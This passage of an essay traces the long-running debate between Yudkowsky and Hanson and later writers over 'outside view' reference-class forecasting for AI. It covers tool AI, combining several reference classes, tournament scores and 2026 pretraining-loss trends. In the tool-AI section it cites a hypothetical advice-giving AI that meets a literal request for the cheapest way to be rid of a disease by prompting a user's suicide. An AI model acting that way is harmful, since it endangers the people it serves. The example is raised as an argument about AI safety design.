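Yudkowsky's second example concerns people who want to broadcast messages to aliens, on the theory that any advanced civilisation must be peaceful or it would have destroyed itself. Hanson had cited this reasoning as a case where an inside view does badly compared with the closest track record. Yudkowsky thought the conflict was between two inside views, since one could just as easily observe that nobody seems to have consumed the stars and conclude that any aliens within radio range are environmentalists.

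Hanson replied that the obvious outside view of contact with aliens was to look at earlier examples of contact, though he granted that the uneaten stars were weak evidence too. Yudkowsky asked why Hanson didn't instead extrapolate from the trend of contacts becoming more peaceful as technology advanced, and predict extremely peaceful aliens. He thought Hanson had reasoned more or less this way when arguing that AIs would trade with us. Yudkowsky had the same suspicion as in 2005 about how people choose a reference class, and added that calling the result an "outside view" then hides the reasoning behind the choice. His example shows how easily this could happen, because both classes consist of real encounters but support opposite predictions.

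### Evidence from beyond homework

The commenter who cited Tetlock against the homework examples also cited the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who had written of the "robust beauty" of simple linear models. The commenter granted that large pressures, such as the instability of the Soviet Union, affected political events, and that someone could in principle have predicted those events by thinking about the causes. But in practice, the acknowledged experts weren't good enough at using such insights to improve their forecasts on average. Experts who relied on one coherent ideology did particularly badly.

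This is a better challenge to Yudkowsky than the homework studies, because it concerns people who reason about causes for a living. Besides doubting the experts' incentives, he replied that he had read Dawes on medicine and that the result didn't quite match the distinction between inside and outside views. As he recalled it, doctors judge several aspects of a patient's condition, and a formula puts their judgements on a common scale and adds or subtracts them:

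score = ±z₁ ± z₂ ± z₃ ...

where each z is one judgement. The researchers make up the weights, setting each at plus or minus one, yet the score beats the same doctors' overall verdict.

Yudkowsky is right that this isn't a pure outside view. The doctors supply the judgements, and someone has to know enough medicine to decide which ones count for the patient and which against. The doctors seem to do worse when they combine those judgements in their heads. Similarly, the students' plans in the homework studies contained useful information but needed a mechanical correction.

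Dawes's finding gives some support to Hanson's suspicion of long chains of intuitive reasoning, even in cases unlike homework. It doesn't support ignoring the details of a case, since the formulas use those details. Researchers know the formulas work because they have compared the predictions with what happened to many patients. Nobody can do that for a formula about self-improving AI.

### Scoring past disputes

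A commenter on the February post proposed, much as Hanson had earlier, collecting past disagreements in which one side had relied on an outside view based on only vague similarities, and counting how often each side was right. The commenter thought Yudkowsky might dismiss even a good record by saying that all those disputes were radically different from his own, and that this might not be a very good response.

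Yudkowsky expected such a study to find that outside views do worse as the new case becomes less like the old ones, and that the weak inside view gradually catches up. He thought the trend might extend to larger differences, such as the one between AI and everything before it. But he saw several ways the choice of cases could spoil the result.

Supporters of the outside view might count the best predictions as outside views, by finding a suitable reference class afterwards or by pointing out that the successful forecaster had mentioned some history. They might then compare these with the average of many wild predictions that a sensible person at the time would have doubted. Supporters of the inside view could cheat too, by picking out the one person in a crowd who happened to be right. Famous cases also tend to be ones where events broke with past trends, which would make outside views look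 worse than they are. If researchers include only disputes, they leave out questions whose answers were too obvious to argue about.

His remedy was for both sides to inspect the method and write down their predictions before anyone looked at the results. This would help with the counting, but someone would still have to decide which view each historical figure had taken. As Yudkowsky remarked, people in major historical disputes didn't describe themselves as advocates of the outside view or the weak inside view.

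He also predicted that people who had appealed to history would turn out to have disagreed with one another, as taw and Hanson did about the Singularity. If so, a high average score for outside views wouldn't settle the question about AI. Yudkowsky asked the commenter which outside view to use for the intelligence explosion if "the" outside view usually proved right. To answer that, the study would also have to record how people chose their reference classes and which ways of choosing had worked.

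## Later disputes over the same question, from 2012 to 2026

### Software that only gives advice

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long criticism of the Singularity Institute, the research group where Yudkowsky worked. He complained that it had neglected a possibly safer design, which he called tool AI. He thought an advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which works out a route and shows it to the driver, who can ignore it. He expected programmers to build AI like this anyway, because most software makes suggestions and leaves the decision to people.

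That last claim relies on a reference class, and Yudkowsky answered it with counterexamples in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). A computer reallocates its memory without asking anyone, cars adjust their own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Yudkowsky suggested that people think of software as giving advice because they mostly notice the small part of it that communicates with them. This reply is better than insisting that AI is unique, because anyone can check whether most software asks for permission.

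Yudkowsky also criticized Karnofsky's sketch of an advice-giving AI, which would predict the outcome of every possible action, score each outcome by the user's wishes, and report the best action. He objected that the sketch left the hard parts unexplained, including how the program would know what the user wants and how it would search through more actions than it could ever check. He borrowed a commenter's example in which someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI reports that they will certainly die of it soon, and they kill themselves, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. The comparison with Google Maps misses this problem, because Google Maps doesn't choose routes by predicting how drivers will react to them.

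In the comments, Yudkowsky said he worried that the discussion was proceeding by analogy to Google Maps, and that such discussions usually turn into reference class tennis. Hanson used the farming and industrial revolutions as his reference class, the futurist Ray Kurzweil used things that follow Moore's law, and nobody could persuade anyone else. Karnofsky replied that they seemed to disagree about how useful this kind of argument can be. Another commenter wrote, less politely, that Yudkowsky was trying to win the game by putting AI in a reference class of his own, "things that are most effectively reasoned about by discussing low level details".

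Yudkowsky answered that by this logic atheism is a religion and bald is a hair colour. He then listed three signs of reference class tennis: everyone has a different favourite class, the new case fails the same-barrel condition, and the person citing the class does so in a way that discourages reply. The commenter pointed out that on this definition nobody playing reference class tennis can be right. They had usually agreed with Yudkowsky about outside views, but said they would now hesitate to use the phrase because it had itself become a way to stop discussion. Yudkowsky conceded that Karnofsky had tried to close off the discussion only a little, and less than Hanson had.

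The retort about low-level details has some force. Arguing from details is a method, and one can ask how often it has worked for technologies that nobody had built yet, which Yudkowsky didn't address with his joke. But the retort doesn't justify Karnofsky's class, because the counterexamples had already shown that much software acts without asking. Later events fit both views to some extent. The first widely used AI systems of the 2020s were chatbots, which mostly gave advice, and companies then built agents that carry out tasks themselves. Yudkowsky had written that programs rely on human help mainly where machines can't yet do the work.

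### Using several classes at once

When people bring different reference classes to a question, they could try using all of them. In *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013), Muehlhauser proposed weighting each class by its relevance, combining the results, and then adjusting the answer with an inside view if there is good reason to. In his example, you are choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar city, and online reviews, a friend's opinion and your liking for Asian food might all point to the same Thai place. But if you have just eaten a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for an hour, you should probably ignore all three for that meal.

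The weights matter a great deal. Take the two made-up classes of beliefs in a new world that gave estimates of 0.5% and 29%. Depending on which class gets nine tenths of the weight, the combined estimate is

0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 29% ≈ 3%, or

0.1 × 0.5% + 0.9 × 29% ≈ 26%.

People who disagreed about the right reference class will probably disagree about the weights for the same reasons. But they would at least have to say how much they rely on each class, which is an improvement.

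One commenter described research by Monteith and colleagues on combining statistical models. A standard method weights the models as if exactly one were correct, and it often predicts worse than cruder methods. The researchers did better with a version that considers mixtures of models. But they had data to check the models against, and nobody has such data for self-improving AI.

Muehlhauser also gave an example where he thought the inside view had worked better. The speed at which processors carry out instructions in sequence had risen steadily for decades, through several changes of hardware, so an outside view predicted that it would keep rising. It stalled around 2004 because of heat and energy use, which engineers understood. A commenter suspected hindsight, and a researcher working for Muehlhauser went through the chip industry's old forecasts. The reports had identified the main causes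 well in advance and warned that speeds might stall between about 2003 and 2005, but the researcher found no one who had predicted that they would. Reports from 2001 to 2005 still listed speeds that proved far too high, though the industry called these targets. Although the engineers made no firm forecast, they knew what might stop the trend and roughly when, which they couldn't have learned from the trend alone.

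David Manheim, a superforecaster (someone whom forecasting tournaments have identified as unusually accurate), argued in *Multitudinous outside views* (2020) that people need some model of the world before they can choose a reference class. To estimate how long Kim Jong-un will live, one could use North Korean men of 37, whose life expectancy Manheim gave as 68, or Kim's own family, in which a brother died at 46 and a grandfather at 82. The ideal class would be dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Muammar Gaddafi was killed after giving up his weapons programme, but it contains only Kim.

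Several commenters asked how to choose among reference classes, and one offered $100 to anyone who could solve the problem by the end of the following year. Manheim didn't think better weights would solve the problem. When forecasting share prices, he had ignored the stock's history and used the range of prices implied by options, contracts whose value depends on where traders expect the price to go. He said this beat superforecasters who had built their own models from past prices. He expected that in difficult fields, combining causal understanding with reference classes would work better than searching for better classes.

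Kahneman gave similar advice in the interview excerpted by Conversable Economist. He deferred to Bent Flyvbjerg, an expert on forecasting large projects, who he thought would tell people to pick more than one reference class. If the statistics roughly agree, the forecast is probably about right, and if they don't, "you need to do some more thinking".

These proposals meet part of Yudkowsky's objection. Someone who has named four classes can hardly claim "the outside view" and end the discussion, which is why Muehlhauser suggested saying "an outside view". Using several classes also gives a wider range of answers. This partly answers Yudkowsky's 2013 complaint that forecasts such as Hanson's doubling time are more precise than anyone's knowledge allows. But each class must still meet the same-barrel condition, so adding a second poor class doesn't improve the first. The classes may even agree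 and all be wrong, if they all come from a history in which people did all the inventing. For self-improving AI the classes plainly disagree, and in that case Kahneman's advice is to keep thinking, as Yudkowsky wanted.

### Should people stop saying "outside view"?

Yudkowsky restated his argument in his 2017 essay "Blind Empiricism", using the same shopping and homework figures. He added a conversation with a startup founder who took the outside view and saw no reason to expect his company to outgrow the average firm in a related industry. Yudkowsky wanted him to work out who would benefit from the product and why they would buy it. The founder was reasonably afraid of making up an explanation. But he seems to have used the industry average as a reason not to look into his own customers, so the inquiry stopped before any argument had begun.

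In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting AI, went further and urged people to "taboo" the phrase. Two years earlier he had reviewed the research on superforecasting and recommended using the outside view much more. Since then he had noticed people, including himself, using the term for many different things, such as extrapolating a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and distrusting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. His list of things that people called inside views was just as mixed, and one well-known model of when advanced AI would arrive appeared on both lists. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class.

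Kokotajlo mostly objected that other practices called "the outside view" seem to gain credibility from experiments that support using reference classes for certain tasks. For example, someone who worries that their friends are too excited about AI might add ten years to their own forecast. They chose the ten years by intuition, and may have ignored biases in the other direction, but they can still say they took the outside view. Kokotajlo wanted people to name the method they had actually used, even if it was only a "wild guess".

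Yudkowsky predicted that people would start calling everything "reference class forecasting". He proposed that anyone whose class fails the same-barrel condition should call the argument an analogy. Another commenter replied that even someone who predicts this year's Christmas shopping from the last ten years has to judge that this year is like the others, so reference class forecasting and analogy differ in degree. This is true, but the difference between Christmas shopping and self-improving AI is very large.

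A later review on LessWrong praised Kokotajlo's examples but rejected the ban on the phrase "outside view". The reviewer had found the distinction between inside and outside views very useful for forming accurate beliefs, and noted that tabooing a word was originally a temporary exercise to help people recall what they meant by it. The reviewer also recalled that bringing up the slogan "taboo the outside view" had not usually helped conversations. Kokotajlo stood by the stronger version of the taboo, said others had found the slogan helpful, and asked for examples. Another reader had never seen anyone use the slogan. With only these recollections to go on, it is hard to say whether the ban did more harm than the phrase.

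Another reader said the post matched their sense that calling Hanson's growth eras an "outside view" made the reasoning sound stronger than it was. But they kept using "outside" for arguments from patterns and "inside" for arguments from mechanisms, without assuming that science had endorsed either. This seems better than banning the terms, as long as the speaker says which pattern they mean.

### Career plans and forecasting tournaments

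*You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class*, a LessWrong post from August 2025, applies the argument to its readers' own lives. It says that the usual success rates for startups and research careers come from people who worked without AI, and that someone who designs a programming language with AI now belongs in the same reference class as designers who have a team of tireless engineers. According to the post, people working with AI can still fail completely, but they could achieve far more than before, so they should be more ambitious and act before AI no longer needs them.

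Doubting the old success rates is reasonable, but the post replaces them with another reference class that nobody has tested. Its readers' competitors also have AI, and a new programming language still has to win users from other languages. A mathematician in the comments guessed that AI tools sped up their own work by a factor of 1.25 at best, and asked to hear from anyone who had gained a factor of five. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but the reply shows that the argument gives no way to tell how far to move from an old average that no longer applies.

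Tournaments provide firmer evidence. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields for predictions about AI and other subjects, and by mid-2025 it could score 38 of the questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability that each group had assigned to the actual AI outcomes.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
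|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. But superforecasters don't use base rates alone. Kokotajlo summarised their method as breaking a question into parts, looking for base rates for those parts, adjusting cautiously, then repeating this from other angles and combining the results. The scores don't show which of these steps made their estimates too low. The four results also aren't independent, because progress in language models contributed to all of them.

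On other technologies, the experts' greater optimism made their forecasts less accurate than the superforecasters'. Their median forecast for the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual price in 2024 was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in a year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the true figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps experts tend to expect a lot from new technology, and AI happened to be the field where that optimism was justified.

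Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend formula either. The institute's explanation is that many of the questions concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly. The result loosely fits Yudkowsky's expectation that outside views do well when the new case resembles the old ones, but it doesn't test his claims about self-improving AI. The institute also found no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on these questions and their beliefs about long-term risks.

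Forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looks at a survey with a much shorter horizon. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, the best score at the start was 2%, or 24% after OpenAI announced its o3 model. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, forecasters expected 60% and AI reached 72.6%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. The respondents were forecasting only a year ahead and had already seen the scores climb.

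### A trend that broke and one that hasn't

A trend in recent AI data also changed abruptly. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. This loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written with Tom Cunningham for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures for 13 models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

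Anyone who had extended the old line in January 2026 would therefore have been badly wrong. Yudkowsky warned about this kind of failure with Moore's law, though the cause here may not have been machines taking over the research. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment, gw (2026) offers the more ordinary explanation that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of human research all at once. gw doesn't claim to know that this is right, but thinks other explanations should have to do better. This explanation also came after the fact, and it would count as a success for the inside view only if someone had used these causes to predict the break beforehand.

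People who followed a different measure would have seen no break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news summary, METR found no matching change in two indexes that combine many tests of ability. The summary reports that OpenAI's loss began to fall four to ten times as fast, depending on how one fits the trend, and that there was a less clear speed-up at Anthropic.

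Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn by trial and error to solve problems and write code. Loss and ability can therefore diverge. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of ability.

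Other measures had sped up earlier. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the length of task AI can complete used to double every seven months, but doubled about every three and a half months in more recent data. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress on other measures accelerated around when reasoning models arrived, but that a single straight line still fits results on WeirdML, a test in which models get only five attempts to submit working code. So even with plenty of recent data about AI itself, a forecaster has to choose which trend to extend, and needs some idea of what each one measures.

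The economy has not entered a new growth era, but this is only weak evidence against either Hanson or Yudkowsky. Hanson predicted that world output would double in weeks, whereas it still grows by a few per cent a year, and at 3% it takes about 23 years to double. But he said only that the change was likely within a century of 2008. Even if it were certain to come in that century, and equally likely in any year, the chance of not seeing it by 2026 would have been 82%. Yudkowsky expected the decisive change to happen inside a single project, perhaps before it had any effect on the economy.
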